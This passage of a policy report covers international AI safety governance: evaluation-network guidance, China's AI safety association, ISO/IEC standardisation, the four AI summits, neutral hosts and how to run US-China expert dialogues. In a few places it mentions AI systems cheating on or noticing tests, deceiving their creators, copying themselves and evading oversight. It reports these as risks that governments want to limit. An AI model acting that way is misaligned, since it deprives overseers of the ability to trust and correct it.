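- adjust instructions and settings on one part of the questions and report results only from another (as a starting point, 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final result)
- run each question several times and report the uncertainty
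- compare a sample of automated grades with human ones
- keep complete logs, and read some of them for signs that the model cheated or noticed the test
- consider other languages and cultures
- write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them

Many of these practices would have prevented problems in the joint tests. Complete logs, for instance, allowed the three teams in 2024 to find out why their maths scores differed.

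The July guidance covers only automated tests of language models with existing question sets, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps someone do more than an internet search would. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. A government worried about biological weapons or runaway agents would need several of the things it omits. The members have agreed on the easier part of the work first and plan to turn to agents next.

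The February list also left five questions open, and three members have since published their own answers to some of them.

| Open question | Answer from a member |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the ability could cause harm? | None yet |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | France: start from the decision that the test will inform, and run light tests before deep ones |
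| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help with weapons, hacking or getting around safeguards |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None yet |
| How should evaluators test a whole system, including its tools? | Singapore: build realistic conditions and judge how the system reached its result as well as the result |

These are papers by individual institutes, and the other members have not adopted them.

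### China's absence and the Chinese association

China was not a founding member of the network and had no national AI safety institute at the time. Adan, Guest and Araujo add that existing members, especially the United States, were worried about how China might misuse AI. China has since created a counterpart to these institutes, but an American government that wants to use the network against authoritarian influence is unlikely to invite China.

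China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, describes it as a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. This structure spared the government from choosing among several groups that wanted to become China's institute.

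| | Chinese association, mid-2025 | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Coalition of existing bodies | New government organisations |
| Main purpose | Represent China abroad and advise its government | Test models and do research, with foreign contacts alongside |
| Tests of frontier models | None of its own, though several members run them | Yes |
| Staff and budget | No separate staff or budget visible | In the UK, over 100 staff and about £50 million a year |

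The association's website was only in English, and its phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government provided it. They think Beijing's main motive was probably to have a voice in international discussions.

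The association is still worth taking seriously because of the people involved. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, have both warned about extreme risks from AI for years. At its launch, the association called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The announcements of the French and Indian institutes, which started a month earlier, did not mention the difficulty of keeping advanced AI under control.

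A foreign institute therefore has to choose its Chinese partner by task. The association suits a discussion of risks or shared principles. For a joint test, the better partners are the members that already test models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it, so American participants would need legal advice first.

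### Ways to involve Chinese experts

**Observer status** would let selected Chinese scientists or institutes attend some of the network's meetings without a vote. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed this for 2024 as an alternative to admitting the Chinese government. Members would hear directly from people who know Chinese models, and could keep sensitive sessions closed. But the American government might object even to observers, and the Chinese government might dislike foreigners choosing who attends. Observers also can't commit any Chinese laboratory to a method. Associate membership for the Chinese government would address that problem, but the American government would find it harder to accept.

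**A working group** would bring Chinese experts into a single project that ends with a specific result, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. The group would also produce something useful that members could judge. But the experts would have to exchange drafts and perhaps code, which raises more security questions than attending a meeting. The first subject would have to be modest, which rules out tests for weapons or hacking capabilities.

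**Parallel tests** would not require membership. A Chinese laboratory and a member of the network would each run the same public questions on the same downloadable model, then publish their scores and settings. They could start almost immediately because Singapore has put its testing software and the datasets from the second joint test online. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the Mandarin part with a newer model and have its own native speakers grade the answers.

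When parallel tests produce different results, the scores alone don't explain why. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean teams had to compare code and logs before they understood a gap of about six points between their scores. Parallel tests would also reveal little about the most dangerous abilities, because neither side would publish its questions on them.

Parallel tests are nevertheless the best place to start because they need the least permission. Singapore would be a good partner, as it led most of the network's multilingual work and has worked with the Beijing Academy on adversarial testing. If the two sides can explain why their first results differ, they will have a concrete reason to set up a working group. Observer status makes more sense after that, when members know which Chinese experts have something to contribute.

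### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, votes for the United States, and a government agency votes for China. Participating members have a duty to vote, while observing members can follow the work and comment. A standard usually takes about three years and goes through these steps:

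1. **Proposal.** Someone, usually a national body, proposes a standard. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least four or five of them must provide experts.
2. **Drafting.** The experts write a text in a working group. Many work for companies, and they speak for themselves more than for their country.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, and the group revises the text until no important objection remains unresolved.
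4. **International vote.** National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication.** If the comments lead to technical changes, there is one more vote before the standard comes out.

Consensus at ISO and the IEC does not require everyone to agree, so neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone, as either could in a UN body with a strict consensus rule.

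Both countries take part because the committee's standards can affect what their companies may sell abroad. Under world trade rules, governments must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that didn't vote would leave its competitors to write the text. It also helps that the discussions are technical. Both countries have put work into the committee from the start. The American body runs its secretariat, and China hosted its first full meeting, in Beijing in 2018.

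The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and checking whether its measures are effective. A company can follow all of it without showing that a particular model is safe. The committee has also agreed on basic terms and on guidance for managing risk. These help in comparing different countries' rules, but they include no test of whether an AI agent will take harmful actions such as breaking into a government website.

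Such a test is hard to standardise because the science changes during the three years it takes to develop a standard. If a national body had proposed a standard on agents right after the Medicare breach in June 2026, the standard would probably appear in 2029. The experts are mostly volunteers with other jobs, and each round of comments takes months. The Evaluation network took only about seven months to go from its San Diego meeting to finished guidance, partly because it had ten members and no formal ballots.

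ISO and the IEC have a quicker option for subjects still developing, the technical specification. It does not need a full international vote, and the committee can later revise it or turn it into a standard. A member of the Evaluation network could ask its national standards body to propose the July guidance in this form. China could then vote on the text without joining the network, and the United States would not have to invite China.

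## The AI summits and the states that offer neutral ground

The Evaluation network and the International AI Safety Report, the expert review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, both began at AI summits. The summits have no secretariat, treaty or fixed membership. Each host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and who drafts the declaration. Because of this, American and Chinese officials could meet in 2023 without long negotiations over rules, but a new host can also drop what the previous one started.

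### Four summits and what they adopted

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | 28 | About the same | Over 100 | About 118 |
| Text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | New Delhi Declaration |
| Countries that signed | 28 | 27 | 58 | 86, later 89 |
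| Who declined | Nobody | China | United States, United Kingdom | Neither the United States nor China |
| Most specific safety content | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Help with weapons, systems that evade oversight, plans for risk thresholds | False information and transparency | A voluntary collection of safety tools |

The table leaves out organisations such as the EU, which signed all four texts.

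In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because the systems don't follow human intentions. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised joint research and national policies suited to each country, but did not agree on any limits for developers.

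Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific. It described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out with companies at what point such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

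China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) calls the reason unclear and suggests that Beijing may not have wanted to endorse a Western-centred approach. Yet the Chinese developer Zhipu was among 16 companies that made a more concrete commitment in Seoul than the one its government did not sign. They promised to publish their own risk thresholds and not to deploy models that exceeded them.

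The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris had only one three-sentence paragraph on safety, apart from passing mentions. The signatories praised the work at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and promised to keep working on false information and transparency. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had planned nine months earlier. Much of the statement was about access to AI, jobs and energy use, which no earlier summit had discussed.

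The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris for different reasons. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the American government objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the wording on inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance also warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text the government could disagree with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Only the British refusal, then, gives any support to the complaint that the Paris text was too weak.

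Both the United States and China signed the New Delhi declaration. About 118 countries attended the summit, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more signatories joined the initial 88 within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration has seven themes, one of which is secure and trusted AI. Its main safety project is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. Their absence probably made it easier for the United States to sign. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) took the American signature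 as a sign of a wider turn to voluntary measures.

Companies also promised less about safety in New Delhi than in Seoul. In one of two voluntary commitments, they agreed to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That evidence could help a labour ministry, but it has little to do with whether a company should release a dangerous model.

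### Did safety lose ground because more states came?

The two small summits produced detailed texts on frontier AI and the two large ones did not, so safety received less attention as attendance grew. But the newcomers may not have caused this. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, 22 also signed the much thinner text in Paris, including Brazil, China, France, India, Japan and Kenya. These governments had accepted strong wording about catastrophic harm in 2023 and could have accepted it again.

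The hosts' priorities and the American government also changed at about the same time. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and the agendas matched the names. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration was much less interested in international work on AI risks than President Biden's had been. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but the host's choice of agenda explains the pattern at least as well as the number of guests does.

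The organisers of the later summits would dispute that a wider agenda was a loss. The Paris signatories described narrowing inequalities between countries as urgent. Global Government Forum reported a call at the New Delhi summit to put "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI". The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, whose country hosts the next summit, praised India in October 2026 for giving a stronger voice to countries neglected in global technology talks, above all in the global South. He also promised continuity between the two meetings, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

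This reply is a good reason to add development to the agenda, but it doesn't explain why governments dropped the thresholds they had planned in Seoul, since a declaration can cover both. The wider agenda also didn't satisfy everyone who wanted it. Some delegates had hoped that New Delhi would help middle powers stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the week brought large investments but few binding commitments, and left some of these delegates with mixed feelings.

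For anyone drafting the next declaration, who signed the earlier ones matters as much as their wording. The Seoul text is the most specific, but China did not sign it. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi text, but it requires almost nothing of them. The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the four that both countries signed and that addresses loss of control. Its wording is therefore the safest starting point, and a drafter could add one action with a date, such as naming an official in each country to receive incident warnings.

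### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product is a report on the science. The British government told the UK Parliament in 2023 that the report would bring together the latest research and help build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full edition before Paris and another before New Delhi. The series has continued through three changes of host, even though the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

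*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its emerging risks and ways to make it safer. More than 100 experts contributed. The list of authors includes both Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of many such warnings. It also includes Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

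Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person. These advisers could not overrule the authors, as was also the case with the interim version. This limit is the main difference from the IPCC.

The UN's Scientific Panel writes about many of the same risks, but it has a different origin and a wider subject.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel's report |
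|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The countries at Bletchley Park | The General Assembly |
| Who writes it | Over 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts with two co-chairs |
| Role of governments | 29 of them nominate advisers | All 193 members can vote on the experts |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | All non-military AI, including its economic and social effects |
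| Published by late 2026 | One interim and two full editions | One preliminary report |

Together, the two reports come close to what Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommended in 2024: a broad UN assessment alongside a faster one by independent scientists. The Safety Report has more detail on weapons and loss of control, but the UN Panel's report is the better basis for a meeting of 150 delegations, because most of their governments had a say in who wrote it. Bengio links the two reports, as does Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who is listed as a contributor to the Safety Report.

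No treaty or UN resolution guarantees another edition of the Safety Report. Its mandate comes from one meeting in 2023, and it still relies on a single government, Britain's. The British technology department released the interim version, according to Brookings, and the 2026 edition carries that department's report number. Switzerland could make the series more secure by asking governments meeting in Geneva to renew the mandate and share the cost.

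### What makes a host neutral

A host needs to be a country where rival states are willing to meet, but it doesn't have to be legally neutral like Switzerland. The best evidence that rivals will come is where they have met recently. A host's description of itself is weaker evidence, because nearly every government that wants to hold a summit calls itself a bridge-builder.

The host state also has to admit every delegate. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, who was due to speak at the General Assembly in New York, so the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Delegates from countries under American sanctions could have similar visa problems at the second Global Dialogue in New York. An organiser should ask the host which individuals it would refuse before anyone applies for a visa.

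Once they arrive, delegates need legal protection against arrest and against searches of their papers and devices. This matters more than usual in talks on AI, because a laptop may hold test results or details of an unfixed security flaw. UN agreements protect government delegates at UN meetings. A national government's own summit falls outside those agreements, so the host has to extend the protection itself. Company staff and academics at an unofficial meeting usually have no immunity and should bring devices with nothing sensitive on them.

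Resident missions, the permanent offices that states keep in a city, make a venue cheaper and more useful. A small country can send a diplomat who already lives there, and officials can keep talking after the ministers leave. These missions help large official meetings most and matter little for a group of twenty scientists.

Finally, a host shouldn't have too much to gain or lose from the result. Almost every country wants AI investment, so some interest is unavoidable. It becomes a problem when the talks deal with something the host sells, buys or depends on. A country with large data centres has a direct stake in rules for inspecting them, even if it has no quarrel with Washington or Beijing.

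### Switzerland and the Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland does well on most of these points. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and met there again a year later to discuss tariffs. About 180 states have permanent missions in the city. Swiss law allows the government to grant immunities to people attending international conferences, including those not organised by the UN. In July 2025 a Swiss official announced that the government had approved 269 million Swiss francs to strengthen Geneva as a centre for international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

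ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, based its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) on a roundtable and written submissions. The contributors thought that Switzerland could not compete on scale, and that its strengths were bringing people together and practical governance. They wanted the summit to produce tools that would remain useful afterwards. The advice is sensible, but participants in a Swiss roundtable about a Swiss summit are likely to be biased in the host's favour.

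The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is back among the main subjects, but the wording could cover anything from a biased hiring tool to an agent that escapes control. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also names Fabiola Gianotti as the government's delegate to coordinate the preparations. She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025.

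Gianotti's experience at CERN could be useful. Scientists from many countries share equipment and data at the laboratory, and its director has to deal with governments that disagree about almost everything else. She has less experience negotiating security commitments, so the Swiss foreign ministry, which helps with the preparations, will probably have to do more if the summit takes up incident notification or limits on developers.

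The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government has decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to save money, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, still expects the summit to succeed. The Seoul summit gives him some support. Most countries sent ministers there instead of leaders, and those ministers produced the most specific safety text of the series. The absence of leaders would matter more if the summit were meant to produce a bargain between Trump and Xi, but they have their own meetings for that.

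The small budget creates a different risk. Companies are to pay part of the cost, according to Blick. The Federal Council has ruled that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's direction, agenda or political results, but outsiders can check this only if the organisers publish who paid, how much and who attended the drafting meetings. The business association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, openly wants to use the summit to position Switzerland as a trustworthy hub for AI investment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in Zurich. A delegation from Beijing or Nairobi may reasonably ask about these commercial ties, though they don't disqualify Geneva and the amounts are tiny compared with the stakes of some other hosts.

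Sanctions limit Swiss neutrality more than money does. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia has since said it no longer regards the country as neutral. Switzerland did not invite Russia to its 2024 peace conference on Ukraine, and China did not attend. This does limited harm to talks on frontier AI, because Russia has little of the world's computing power and the United States and China both still come to Geneva. It would do more harm to a meeting that needed the support of every permanent member of the Security Council.

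The Geneva summit opens seven weeks after the second Global Dialogue in New York, so ministers could follow up on what governments agree there. If governments agree on shared terms for incident reports, for example, ministers in Geneva could name the officials who will use them. The Swiss would need to reserve a session for this well in advance, since the summit lasts only two days.

### Singapore and its consensus on research

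Singapore is better known for discreet meetings than for large ones. The leaders of China and Taiwan met there in 2015, and Trump met North Korea's Kim Jong Un there in 2018. Defence ministers and generals from the United States and many Asian countries come every year for the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference that China often attends. Fewer states have resident missions there than in Geneva, so Singapore is less convenient for a meeting of all UN members.

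Singapore's most useful contribution to AI safety is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. In April 2025, only ten weeks after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore during a large machine-learning conference. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

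The researchers built on the International AI Safety Report and sorted the open problems into three areas. **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how dangerous a system is, before and after its release. **Development** covers building systems that do what their designers intend, and proving that they do. **Control** covers monitoring a running system, stopping it and limiting the damage, in case the first two fail. The participants also looked for subjects on which competitors would gain by sharing their work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues asked a similar question about geopolitical rivals. A planner could use the Consensus to find research topics and the ratings by Bucknall's team to drop the risky ones.

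The Singapore Consensus gives American and Chinese scientists a list of research problems that neither country wrote alone, which saves time at the start of a joint project. Singapore was able to arrange this because it invited researchers and did not ask ministries to approve the text. The document does not bind any government, set deadlines or provide funding, and agreeing that a problem deserves research is easier than agreeing on how to act on the results.

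Restrictions on chip supply now make Singapore's position harder. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will end up in places such as China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Singapore was also embarrassed when Megaspeed, a local cloud company, was accused of passing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

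Singapore's ministries answered that they were studying the rule carefully and talking to American officials about access for Singaporean companies. They added that they don't condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. A host seeking American chips has a reason not to annoy the United States, and Chinese officials will notice that. American officials may wonder whether Singapore is strict enough with Chinese customers.

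Singapore remains a good place to discuss how to test models or prevent agents from escaping control, because the chip rule does not affect those questions. It is a poor place to negotiate how to count chips or inspect data centres, because the result would directly affect its own businesses, so Geneva would be the better choice for those talks.

Neutral venues remove some political obstacles, but American participants remain subject to US export controls wherever they meet. Showing controlled technical data to a Chinese colleague can count as an export even in a hotel in Singapore or Geneva, so lawyers still have to review the slides. Published research is generally exempt, which is another reason to base joint work on public test questions and models that anyone can download.

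### The United Arab Emirates in 2028

The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). It has unusually wide diplomatic contacts. It hosts American forces, belongs to BRICS, trades heavily with China and has arranged several prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. It did not adopt Western sanctions against Russia, so Russian officials can attend a summit there more easily than in Switzerland.

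The United Arab Emirates also has the largest commercial stake of the three hosts. G42, the Emirati company behind the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, develops AI itself, as does the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute. Both joined the companies' safety commitments in Seoul, so the country has some experience with the subject. But the government would be hosting talks about an industry in which it is investing heavily with American partners.

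The new US chip rule also covers the Emirates, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. The US government can therefore decide which Emirati projects get their chips without delay, which gives it influence over the host while the host is drafting a declaration. China could still accept Abu Dhabi as a venue, particularly for a summit about investment and access, but it would have good reason to object if the agenda included limits on computing power.

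The Emirates could reduce these doubts by sharing control of the summit. France did this on a small scale in 2025, when India co-hosted the Paris meeting. A co-chair without large data centres could manage the session on frontier safety, and Bengio's team, rather than an Emirati ministry or company, could present the evidence. Parmelin has already said that Switzerland will work with the Emirates on the handover, so the two governments have time to arrange this.

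## Setting up an unofficial dialogue between experts

Singapore followed its 2025 meeting of researchers with a second one in May 2026 (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, 2026). Smaller unofficial dialogues also let people discuss things a diplomat could not, but no government has to act on their conclusions. Good organisation can't change that, but it can make officials more likely to read the results.

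The most detailed guide is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It focuses on meetings of mostly technical experts, from at least the United States and China, to discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. Little research on such meetings existed, so the guide draws on conflict-resolution handbooks and earlier scientific conferences. Guest, Aird and Heide acknowledged that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, which is a good reason to check their advice against what organisers have done since.

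The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started in 2023. The Safe AI Forum runs the series. Fynn Heide, who heads the Forum, co-wrote the guide with two others, so the fact that IDAIS follows some of the guide's advice is only weak evidence that the advice is right.

| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
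|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Advanced AI in general | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
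| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | Legal thresholds for testing before release, shared threat information, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

### Step 1: Fix a purpose

An organiser may want to improve relationships between experts, produce a public statement, or privately test an idea that governments might later adopt. Building relationships takes repeated contact but no written text. A public statement needs well-known signatories and time for drafting. Testing an idea requires participants who can take it to serving officials.

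KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) gives an example of testing ideas in unofficial dialogues before formal negotiations. China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the National Security Council, says the American side used unofficial dialogues to suggest who might meet and what they might discuss. Officials then took these ideas into formal negotiations, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

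Organisers may want to check first whether an existing dialogue could take up the subject, because its members already know each other. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that the Chinese organisation Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua have run one on AI and national security since 2019.

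A dialogue's purpose is too broad if every subject on the agenda gets a single half-hour session. IDAIS has avoided this by giving each meeting a different, fairly narrow subject. It is also a bad sign if participants start trading concessions on behalf of their countries, which they have no mandate to do.

### Step 2: Choose an organiser and a funder both sides accept

The wrong sponsor can hurt a dialogue for years. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and gave a lot of money afterwards. Critics thought he favoured communism, and Guest and colleagues think the conferences lost credibility in the United States because of him. Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations with no strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on the countries taking part.

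A single independent organiser can decide quickly and keep control of the agenda. Two hosts, one from each side, take longer to agree, but each can vouch for the meeting in its own country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) combine both approaches. The Safe AI Forum stays in charge and works with different partners, such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice and two research institutes in Shanghai.

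Government or party bodies can also host, and often do in semi-official talks. The Asia Society, an American organisation, and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department held the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40 people took part, including Chinese officials, and that AI was among the subjects. A host like this brings officials to the talks, but it may also shape what the public hears about them. Much of the Global Times article repeats the department's release and its head's speech.

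If guests from one country keep declining, or newspapers routinely identify the dialogue by its donor, the organiser has probably chosen badly. Publishing all donors' names at the start makes such press coverage less likely.

### Step 3: Choose participants and decide how many return

Guest and colleagues want participants who will follow the meeting's rules, look beyond official positions and have good contacts in the organisations they hope to influence. They would include some people who are friendly towards the other country and some who are hostile to it. Participants should also know how little influence some of the others have over their own organisations. Otherwise they may feel betrayed when a company or ministry does the opposite of what its employee recommended.

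Guests from third countries make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But most countries with many AI experts are American allies. Among the ten countries that produced the most AI research in the guide's data, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. Inviting the obvious experts can therefore leave the Chinese side outnumbered.

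Returning participants already trust each other and know the rules, while new ones bring other skills and contacts. The signature lists that IDAIS publishes give an idea of its balance. In Beijing, 11 of the 24 signatories had signed before. In Venice it was 16 of 31, and in Shanghai 21 of 32, so the share rose from 46% to 66%. (The lists are an imperfect record of attendance: Zhang was at the Venice meeting but isn't among its signatories.)

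Two thirds is high for a series that wants to persuade people outside its circle. About half seems a better target, with some places reserved for people who have never attended. Organisers should check the share for each country separately, because a stable group from one side may be meeting strangers from the other every time.

### Step 4: Set an agenda that avoids sensitive capabilities

The safest topics are concepts, published findings and the subjects that Bucknall's team rated as low-risk for rivals to share. Participants should agree beforehand not to reveal technical details that would help someone build a more capable model. Guest and colleagues suggest leaving out researchers who work on frontier systems unless the meeting needs them. IDAIS, by contrast, has signatories from Anthropic and from the Chinese developers Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun. Including them adds some risk of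 leaks, but a company is more likely to listen to its own staff.

Guest and colleagues also advise spending little time on military AI, because participants easily start thinking about who is winning. This advice suits a meeting about accidents, but it would have ruled out the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits that dialogue with helping to prepare the official US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024. Organisers who choose a military subject need participants with security experience, and they need tighter rules on what participants may say.

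When discussion gets stuck, a small working group can help. One expert on unofficial diplomacy suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make more progress than a group of people from different professions, since they have their work in common. A facilitator can also point out what participants have missed. In one dialogue, each side thought its own politics were complicated and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first.

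Some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese, so participants can write a glossary together. This is a useful first task because it is technical and ends in a finished product.

The agenda has failed if questions about risks turn into questions about training methods, or if participants spend more time discussing which country is ahead than what could go wrong.

### Step 5: Choose the place

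The usual advice is to meet on neutral ground, and the guide names Singapore and Switzerland. IDAIS, however, has held two of its five meetings in China, two in the United Kingdom and one in Italy.

A large advantage of meeting in a rival's country is that its officials can come. IDAIS says its scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives after the discussions in both Beijing and Shanghai. It has never met in the United States, and it mentions no similar session with American officials in its accounts of the first four meetings. If the aim is to influence both governments, a meeting in or near Washington would be a sensible next step.

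Neutral ground is better for a first meeting, or when participants fear trouble at home. The venue should also be easy to reach, and comfortable enough that people stay for dinner and talk informally. Visa problems kept some scientists away from the Pugwash conferences. If visa problems keep excluding the same people, or one side speaks freely only during walks outside, the meetings need to move.

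### Step 6: Agree rules on attribution

Most organisers use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, joined several unofficial AI talks in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026 and told KPBS that people speak more candidly in such settings. The rule also keeps a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it.

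Organisers will find it harder to decide whether to keep the list of participants secret. Secrecy protects participants from political attacks, but openness gives them credit for taking part and makes the result more believable. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing only some of the names and saying that the list is incomplete. They don't think organisers could or should hide the names from governments, so nobody should promise participants that level of secrecy.

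Press reports that quote participants by name are an obvious sign that the confidentiality rules have failed. Prepared statements are a less obvious sign, because participants who read from a script probably expect their words to be repeated outside the meeting.

### Step 7: Decide what to publish

If the organisers publish nothing, participants can explore ideas without having to defend them later. A short summary can list the subjects discussed, areas of agreement and open questions. A signed statement attracts the most attention and shows each government that experts on the other side share its worries. This could weaken the argument that safety measures are pointless because the rival country will never adopt any.

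Drafting a joint statement takes time that participants could spend talking, and everyone has to accept the wording. IDAIS has published one after every meeting, usually in English and Chinese. The versions need to match, because small errors in translating Chinese policy documents have caused misunderstandings in the United States.

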